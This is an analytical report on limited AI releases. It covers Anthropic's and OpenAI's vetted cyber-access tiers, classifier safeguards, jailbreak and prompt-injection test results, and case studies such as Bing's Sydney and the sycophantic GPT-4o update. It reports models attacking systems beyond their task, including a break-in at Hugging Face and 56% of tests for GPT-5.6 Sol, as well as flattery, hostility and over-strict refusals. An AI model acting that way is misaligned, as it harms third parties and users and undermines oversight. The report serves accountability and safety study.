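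Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on safeguards that would let it offer similar abilities to the public. It planned to try them first on a new Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, so that a mistake in the safeguards would do less damage.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. They were the same underlying model. Fable came with classifiers for three kinds of request:

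- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model

When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user. A false alarm is less annoying than a refusal would be, because the user still gets an answer from a fairly good model, so Anthropic could flag more requests. It sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

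Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that they were stricter than it would have liked and sometimes caught harmless requests. The average doesn't reflect the large differences between users, since an advertising copywriter might never trigger a classifier and a biologist might trigger one every day. It also counts correct and false alarms together, so it doesn't show how often Fable's classifiers were wrong.

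Because the two versions share their weights, anyone who can reliably get past Fable's classifiers effectively has Mythos 5. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

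Anthropic began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including that of business customers, because an attacker can split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests that are hard to recognise as harmful unless they are seen together. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

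Anthropic also lifted safeguards by subject. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, while selected biologists were to get a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Biologists have no special need for help with hacking, so there is no reason to accept that risk as well. Keeping the cybersecurity safeguards also limits how much of the model's ability a biologist could misuse if Anthropic admits the wrong one.

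Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both models within days because of a US government directive. Anthropic later restored them.

### Fewer false alarms in later versions

The next pair was Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic now letting the public use Fable to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The 60% therefore does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers had become. The biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than at Fable 5's launch, but Anthropic still sent questions about professional research to its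 Opus models.

Published results for both versions of a model give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the successors released in November, reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research. The tests are different, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards improved. But both gaps are small enough that most people lose little by using Fable. The losses fall mainly on security staff and life scientists, the people Anthropic wants to vet.

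### From invitations to applications

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security work with three. All three cover the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the safeguards differ by level.

Defense Access is for work like analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems like power grids and aircraft controls, and allows up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for this level. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to it without requiring new approval for current models.

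Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan, a physical identity document and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. About 50 organisations could use a Mythos model in April, and by December someone who hunts for software flaws at home could apply for one. That person gets a more restricted version than the Glasswing partners, so you can no longer tell from the name "Mythos" which safeguards are missing.

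Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, asks for more evidence at the higher levels. A security testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can show that it has been in business for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and has recently done such work. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

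A genuine organisation can still fail vetting. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the organisation to hand over access. It also applies more caution to firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the abilities on.

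Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers, and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government.

### Results without access to the model

Vetting every defender would take a long time, and a small hospital may not have the staff to use a powerful hacking model safely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to help such organisations without giving them the model. A security product runs Mythos in the background for one fixed task and returns a finished result, such as a suggested fix for a program. The customer can't ask the model for anything else.

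For security work, a product whose customers can't direct the model is probably safer than direct access, because customers can't rephrase a forbidden request until it works. This depends on the product being well designed, for instance to resist prompt injection through the code it scans. Anthropic accepts applications for such products, but not yet for those that let customers write their own prompts.

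OpenAI has a similar scheme, in which approved security firms such as Accenture and Cloudflare use its models on behalf of their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that the customers don't get direct access. A cap on users means less here, because it limits how many people can instruct the model but not how many depend on its work. A single approved firm might serve thousands of organisations.

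### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it announced it was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026).

Anthropic initially picked a small group of important organisations to receive access, while OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that OpenAI should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and favoured clear criteria and automated checks. These make it easier to admit small organisations, but also give dishonest applicants a fixed set of requirements to prepare for. The two approaches have since become more similar, as Anthropic now accepts applications and OpenAI has added access levels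 that require individual approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power because the companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could use the same model with fewer classifier refusals, but the model still blocked activities like stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for work such as authorised attacks on a customer's network. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

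In August OpenAI named the two vetted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model based on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be more permissive and better at some security tasks. OpenAI then measured how often each version responded to a set of advanced security requests.

| Version | Share of advanced requests it completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
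| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers that screened security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference on the test because the model's trained refusals remained. OpenAI had to train another model to raise the result from 2% to 95%. Those refusals therefore still guard against misuse if OpenAI vets a Blue user incorrectly. The test used only advanced requests, so Blue may make a much bigger difference to everyday defensive work.

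The results come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which says OpenAI will publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date". Google said much the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. OpenAI's delay is easier to justify because it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber only to vetted users and published some results at launch.

OpenAI also protects the accounts by requiring individuals to sign in with a hardware security key. This small physical device works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture the login as it could a password. The company monitors use, limits it to approved purposes and requires users to make legal declarations. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access. In OpenAI's current apps, the standard safeguards apply until the user switches to the lighter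 ones, which prevents accidental use of the lighter ones for ordinary work.

The companies' current levels are fairly similar:

| Purpose | Anthropic, December 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Public models, such as Fable 5.2, with standard safeguards | Public models, such as Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Defensive work | Defense Access, open to individuals | Daybreak Blue, open to individuals |
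| Authorised attacks on a system | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations |
| Most restricted | Specialized Access, for tests of critical systems, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with separate approval |

### What OpenAI limited with Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after rating it the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It limited Astra in two ways, one of which was a short staged release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that some Daybreak organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days". This delayed the public's access but did not lower the standard the model had to meet for public release.

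OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This was trusted access, because those testers could use the model for work that its safeguards would block for everyone else. Mythos Preview is harder to classify because Anthropic restricted who could use it at all and released no public version of the same model with which to compare its safeguards.

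The two limits on Astra lasted for very different lengths of time. OpenAI had said that Daybreak Blue users would get the advanced abilities after the first testers. In November, it still offered Blue users Astra only with standard safeguards and reserved the lighter ones for Daybreak Red, though it said it was working to change this. The same was true of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Blue users could get fewer refusals from some less powerful models, so OpenAI was matching the amount of vetting it required to each model's abilities.

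Everyone else got a more restricted model than before. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI can also make the safeguards stricter for particular users. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Users must apply for trusted access, but OpenAI can flag someone who has never applied. A security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious might find the model less helpful than the public version until they get verified.

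### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

People Anthropic had not vetted started using Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and Fortune (2026) summarised its report. The users were a handful of people in a private Discord channel who got in with the credentials of one member, who worked for an outside contractor. They also used public information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

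The group then used Mythos regularly for two weeks, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had not used it for cybersecurity. This is reassuring if true, but Anthropic's vetting had nothing to do with it, since the same credentials would have worked for someone with worse intentions.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the systems of an outside supplier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that it may have learned of the access from someone else rather than from its own monitoring. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) argued that the incident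 raised doubts about a limited release that Anthropic had presented as cautious. CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

The group got in through a supplier, so even perfect vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have stopped them. The chats that Anthropic ran without its biological weapons classifiers until April 2026 were with contractors. A company has to count everyone who can reach a less restricted model, including testers, suppliers and its own staff as well as the customers who applied for it.

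Anthropic kept expanding the programme, and by early June had roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in it. A week later it announced that it would keep traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. Such records can help show what someone did after getting in without permission. Rules that followed in October also cover some of the weak points from April, though the incident may or may not have prompted them. An organisation that relies on outside testers can't share its access with them, because the testing firm has to apply for itself. If an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. These rules apply to customers, so they wouldn't by themselves have covered the supplier.

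### Other ways vetting can fail

An attacker can get around vetting by stealing a vetted user's account. A common target is the API key, a long password that lets a program use the model. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code that other people can read. Under Defense Access, Anthropic currently requires keys to expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys, and customers will also have to use sign-in credentials that fake login pages can't steal.

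These measures don't help against an insider, who has a working account and a legitimate reason to sign in. Anthropic requires organisations at the two higher levels to declare that they carry out background checks and use devices they control. Limits on the number of users also help, but a group of thousands still carries a considerable risk, even if each person is very reliable. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have access. Nobody knows the true rate of misuse, but if each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year, the chance of at least one case would be about 39%, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be over 99%.

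A company may also admit the wrong person. Checking identity documents makes applicants easier to trace, which probably discourages some of them, but it doesn't show what they intend to do. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a certificate but also gives impostors more chances. An impostor with a 5% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of getting in at least once. Reviewers can make later attempts much harder by comparing each application with the earlier ones.

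Even after admitting an honest firm, the company can't easily tell whether a particular task is authorised. A tester may say that a bank has agreed to a simulated attack, but the model can't reliably verify this with the bank. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic is still relying on the applicant's word, so it needs monitoring to catch problems that the application process missed.

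Monitoring conflicts with privacy, however, and many businesses do not want an AI company to store descriptions of the weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on uses it couldn't see. Anthropic keeps data by default, but organisations already exempt from its storage rules can use the less restricted models internally without Anthropic keeping any data. It is also developing a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers and checks them automatically. The customer would do any human review unless the two agreed otherwise. This is sensible if the main danger is an outsider with a stolen account, but a senior person at the customer who misused the model might have some influence over the review.

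Finally, a model may misbehave even when its user is trustworthy. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry a greater risk of both misuse and misalignment, meaning that they may act against what their users or developers want. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI built a simulation to see whether other models would attack nearby systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had instructed the models to develop exploits and removed the usual safeguards, so the 56% figure does not predict how often this behavior would occur with a customer.

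It does show why checking the user isn't enough. A penetration tester with an excellent record could authorize an agent to attack one server and find that it has also attacked another company's. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run their agents in isolated environments and specify which systems they may touch. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. The safety of third parties depends partly on how carefully the customer follows this advice, which OpenAI can't determine by checking a passport or requiring a hardware key.

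## What limited releases have found and what they have missed

Companies mostly run limited releases to find faults before the public does. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published results from trials where this more or less worked. But Google and OpenAI have also tested products on small groups, seen nothing that worried them enough to stop, and then had to fix the products hurriedly after launch.

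### Rule-breaking images from DALL·E 2

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 creates images from written descriptions. The company first released it to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). One obvious danger was that people would use it to make sexual or violent images, which OpenAI's content policy restricts.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported results on 18 May 2022, about a month into the preview. Early users had created over 3 million images. OpenAI flagged possible violations in less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, so at most about 1 in 6,700 downloaded or shared images was a confirmed violation. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

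This rate is low, but it doesn't cover all 3 million images. A violent picture that someone made and then closed would not have counted, nor would a shared image that broke the rules but that no one flagged. OpenAI had also asked early users not to share photorealistic images with faces, which ruled out some of the most harmful possible uses of the model.

OpenAI used the preview to improve its text filters and its automatic detection of violations. Users also flagged biased images, which helped the company develop and evaluate a fix for requests like "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

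In May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. It started a paid beta in July that brought in over a million people, and dropped the waitlist in September. By then, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, and the company had strengthened its filters again (OpenAI (2022)). Jang's figures describe a much smaller group, many of whom OpenAI had chosen because it trusted them, so they are weak evidence about how later users behaved.

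The preview worked well for problems OpenAI already expected. The company knew which images it didn't want and had reviewers to look at the suspicious ones.

### Long conversations with Bing Chat

Microsoft was less prepared for what its testers found. In February 2023 it opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to people from a waitlist. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that testers in more than 169 countries had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up.

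After 15 or more questions in a conversation, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. This description was mild compared with the disturbing conversation that Kevin Roose of the New York Times published soon afterwards, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, its internal code name.

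Within days, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the chatbot's memory of the conversation. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to another instalment of Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. Most testers therefore lost little, but 1% of a popular chatbot's conversations still involves a lot of people.

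The limit stopped conversations well before the point where trouble usually began, but didn't make the model any better at handling long ones. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and planned to go to 100 a day. Microsoft removed the waitlist on 4 May, about three months after the preview began (Microsoft, 2023).

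This limited release looks less successful given that Microsoft had already tested a chatbot called Sydney in India, where it showed much the same fault. According to Fortune (2023), a user there wrote on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes another user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum didn't seem to know what the complaint was about.

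Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said after the February launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The testers in India had found the fault and described it in plain English, but their reports don't seem to have reached anyone who could act on them.

Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun the Indian tests in late 2020 with earlier models. A New Yorker investigation found that the company also tested GPT-4 there in 2022 without telling users, as summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against this test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*,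 citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. If these reports are right, both testers and OpenAI had warned Microsoft before it opened the February preview.

### Hidden instructions in Claude for Chrome

Much of the evidence in Anthropic's Chrome pilot came from simulated attacks rather than from the 1,000 testers. The first improvement, which cut the success rate of hidden hostile instructions from 23.6% to 11.2%, came from in-house tests before the pilot. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* also describes a separate set of four browser-specific attacks, such as instructions in invisible form fields. New protections reduced their success rate from 35.7% to zero.

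Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such a tool would be a good idea. The tests, however, used an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend, in which the extension acts without asking for approval. Testers who kept the normal settings could stop some attacks if they read the approval requests.

By November, Anthropic had a tougher test, in which a simulated attacker combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the four models tested.

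| Model | No extra safeguards | Safeguards from August | Safeguards from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards had halved the attack success rate in Anthropic's first test, but they reduced it by less than a quarter against this attacker. The new safeguards reduced it by at least 80%. Anthropic extended the beta to everyone on the Max plan on 24 November and to its other paid plans on 18 December, less than four months after the pilot began.

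The November 2025 safeguards, which had looked so good when Anthropic widened access, also did almost nothing against stronger attacks. Anthropic used these attacks, from professional red-teamers, for the official general release in 2026. Attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest ones available in November 2025. Newer models with newer safeguards let through at most 0.3%.

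Twice, a harder test has made the previous safeguards look weak, and a still harder one might do the same to the current ones. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". The pilot was still useful because it limited the extension to 1,000 people for three months while the company replaced safeguards that a persistent attacker could usually get past. With hindsight, the expansion in December was riskier than the November results suggested.

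It is harder to tell what the testers themselves contributed. Anthropic says real-world monitoring is one source of the attacks it trains Claude to resist, along with automated attackers and outside red-teamers. The company doesn't report in its announcements how many attacks the testers encountered or which fixes came from their experience.

### False alarms in Codex Security

Testers can contribute more when they can recognise the fault. One example is Codex Security, OpenAI's agent for finding security flaws in software. It began as Aardvark, in a private beta in October 2025, and moved to a wider research preview in March 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026).

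A security tool that raises too many false alarms wastes its users' time, and they eventually stop reading its warnings. OpenAI reported that over the beta, the agent's false positives fell by more than 50% across all the code repositories it scanned, and it overstated the severity of flaws more than 90% less often. In one case, noise from repeated scans of the same code fell by 84%.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that during 30 days of the trial, the agent scanned over 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a program) and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws. That is about one critical flaw for every 1,500 commits.

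OpenAI's improvements are relative, so a 50% fall could mean a drop from 60% to 30% or from 10% to 5%. A tool can also reduce false alarms by reporting less, but it would then miss more real flaws. Developers can recognize a false alarm by examining it, but they usually can't notice a flaw the agent didn't report, so the beta was better suited to fixing false alarms than to finding out what the agent missed.

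### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers that appear above its normal search results, to everyone in the United States. Data Phoenix noted that the feature had barely come out of Search Labs, where people sign up to try experimental features. Within weeks, people were sharing answers that treated eating rocks as a serious question and suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

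Besides letting volunteers try the feature, Google ran red-teaming before the launch, evaluated samples of typical queries, and tested the feature on a share of its search traffic, according to its *AI Overviews*. The company found that the answers were about as accurate as its featured snippets, the older boxes at the top of the results that quote a web page.

Google's explanation for the answer about eating rocks is convincing. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the subject seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the system treated that article as a source. A sample of typical queries will almost never include this question, and neither will a trial with volunteers unless one of them happens to ask something absurd.

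The pizza answer is harder to excuse, because how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza is a fairly ordinary question. The answer came from a discussion forum where somebody had been joking or trolling. In both cases the system treated a joke as a serious answer. Google could have tested for this fault deliberately, for instance by collecting well-known satirical articles and forum jokes and asking questions that they appear to answer. Google would probably have learned more from that than from another million ordinary searches.

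Some of the problem arose only because of the launch. Once the first odd answers became popular, people seemed to invent nonsensical searches to produce more of them, and others shared faked screenshots. Google said the dangerous answers in some of these screenshots, such as those about smoking during pregnancy, had never appeared.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, drew less on satire, and limited answers based on users' posts where these could be misleading. It also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had led to a violation of its content policies. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often answers were wrong or absurd. Google didn't publish the accuracy figure behind its comparison with featured snippets.

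### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, much more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's testers could easily have encountered this fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

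Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the model. The users liked the update, and the results of OpenAI's automated tests were generally good too.

OpenAI's expert testers spent time talking to each new model before its launch, and a few said that this one felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy. The company relied on its measurements rather than these testers' vague feeling.

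OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The measurements had a flaw that more users would not have fixed. OpenAI had trained the update partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable. It then tested the result partly by counting the same kind of ratings. People may well click the thumbs up when told they are right to be furious with a relative. Testing with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update, but would not have shown whether the model was too agreeable.

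The company also thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial could have combined to cause the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, who helped design its models, said that the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who by then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which collected these statements, took the process as a sign that OpenAI had released the update too early.

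OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within two days of finishing the rollout. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could respond quickly because the model ran on its own computers, but hundreds of millions of people had already been able to ask the flattering version for advice.

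Afterwards, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give detailed feedback. Volunteers are less typical than randomly chosen users, but they can explain what bothers them, which is difficult to do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

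### Galactica, an open demo

Meta skipped a limited release for Galactica, a language model for scientists that it had trained on data including 48 million papers. It put a public demo online on 15 November 2022, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*, and took it down two days later.

Galactica could summarise research and write scientific text, but Vice reported that some of its citations credited real authors with papers that did not exist. Searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of its filters. Every output carried a warning that it might be unreliable. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* quotes the linguist Emily Bender calling Galactica's behaviour "entirely predictable".

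Galactica's open demo quickly exposed many faults because scientists knew their own publications and could spot a false citation at once. A limited release to a few hundred of them would probably have found the same problems with much less damage to Meta's reputation. It would also have shown the company how people understood the tool. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica was a research project but that people expected a product that could write their papers. She said that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations and that she would "manage the release" if she did it again.

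But the outcry is a poor measure of how bad the model was. Pineau said Galactica made things up less than other models. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, also made things up, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI had been open about the problem and had not presented ChatGPT as a tool for science.

Meta asked researchers to fill in a form before they could download its next language model, Llama. Someone leaked the weights a week after the release, which ended Meta's control over who could use the model.

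### Why some trials worked better

The number of testers explains little about which trials succeeded. It is more useful to ask whether the testers could encounter the fault, whether the company was looking for it, and what happened to reports of problems.

| Trial | Could testers run into the fault? | Was the company looking for it? | What happened to the bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Yes | Yes, through flags and human review | Better filters during the preview |
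| Sydney in India | Yes | Apparently not | Complaints stayed on a support forum |
| Bing Chat preview | Yes | It studied long chats after the launch | Turn limits within days |
| Claude for Chrome | Perhaps rarely | Yes, with simulated attacks | New safeguards before and after wider access |
| Codex Security | Yes, for false alarms | Yes | Fewer false alarms by the wider preview |
| AI Overviews | Hardly ever | Not closely enough | Repairs after the launch |
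| GPT-4o update | Yes | No | OpenAI launched despite its experts' doubts |

Testers need to use the product as later users will, and matching them in age or nationality doesn't ensure that. The ordinary ChatGPT users in OpenAI's A/B test were a better match for later users than the artists who tried DALL·E 2, but their trial was less useful. Google's test on real search traffic also had representative users, but they were not yet asking the questions that would expose the product's faults. For rare or hostile requests, simulated attackers and determined pranksters can be better testers than a representative sample.

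A company can also easily be reassured by measuring something close to a fault instead of the fault itself. Microsoft's 71% figure and OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings both measured whether people were pleased, which is a sensible way to find a slow or useless chatbot. To learn whether a chatbot becomes hostile after an hour, or agrees with whatever people tell it, a company has to look directly at conversations where that might happen.

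The two Sydney trials are the best evidence that finding a fault is not enough. Users in India and in the February preview made strikingly similar complaints, but a forum post got only a puzzled reply from customer service, while Microsoft could not ignore an article in the New York Times. The preview may have worked partly because journalists were among the testers and were free to write about it. If Microsoft had made them sign confidentiality agreements, it would have had to rely on the channels that had failed before. OpenAI's expert testers had a much better channel, since the people deciding on the launch knew about their doubts. But the testers had no authority to delay the release, and the company had no rule that such doubts should outweigh a good score.

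### What companies leave out

Nobody can tell from these cases how often limited releases succeed, because companies decide what to publish and have good reasons to publish improvements. Microsoft didn't initially reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India, and without the forum posts, the public might have thought the trouble first appeared in the February preview. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank, but the company wrote it after the fault had become public.

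Limited releases could be more or less effective than the known cases suggest, because some cases never become public. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a company quietly abandons a product after a bad trial, even though the limited release has then worked as intended. They also rarely hear about a fault that a trial missed if the people it harmed never connected the harm with the product.

Even an honest company can unintentionally choose a test that makes its product look good. Anthropic did publish the 16.7% figure that made its earlier safeguards look poor, but only alongside their replacements. By then, the extension had been open to all paying customers for many months.

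## How the law treats prototypes and limited releases

Companies still choose much of what they publish about their limited releases, but the law now requires some of it. Under the main laws, a company's duties depend on whether it has "deployed" a model, placed it on the market or offered a service to the public, not on whether it calls the system a "beta" or an "experiment". Each law sets that threshold differently.

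### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't mention the general public. It excludes access a company gives "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

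A company can therefore let outside red-teamers test a model without deploying it. Giving a model of this size to partners like those in Project Glasswing probably counts as deployment, because those partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, even though Anthropic also wanted to learn from them.

Large trials are harder to classify. Suppose a company lets 500,000 people use a prototype as an everyday assistant and studies their ratings. The users want answers and the company wants an evaluation, but the law doesn't specify whose purpose counts. A court would have good reason to look at what people did with the model, since otherwise any company that collects feedback could avoid the law. The law wouldn't have covered Google's 2022 prototypes anyway, because training LaMDA took far less computing power than the law's threshold.

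A developer must publish a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" model by the day of deployment. The basic report is short and covers things like the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can serve as the report. Google argued that documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro could wait until general availability, but it could no longer make that argument for a model above the threshold.

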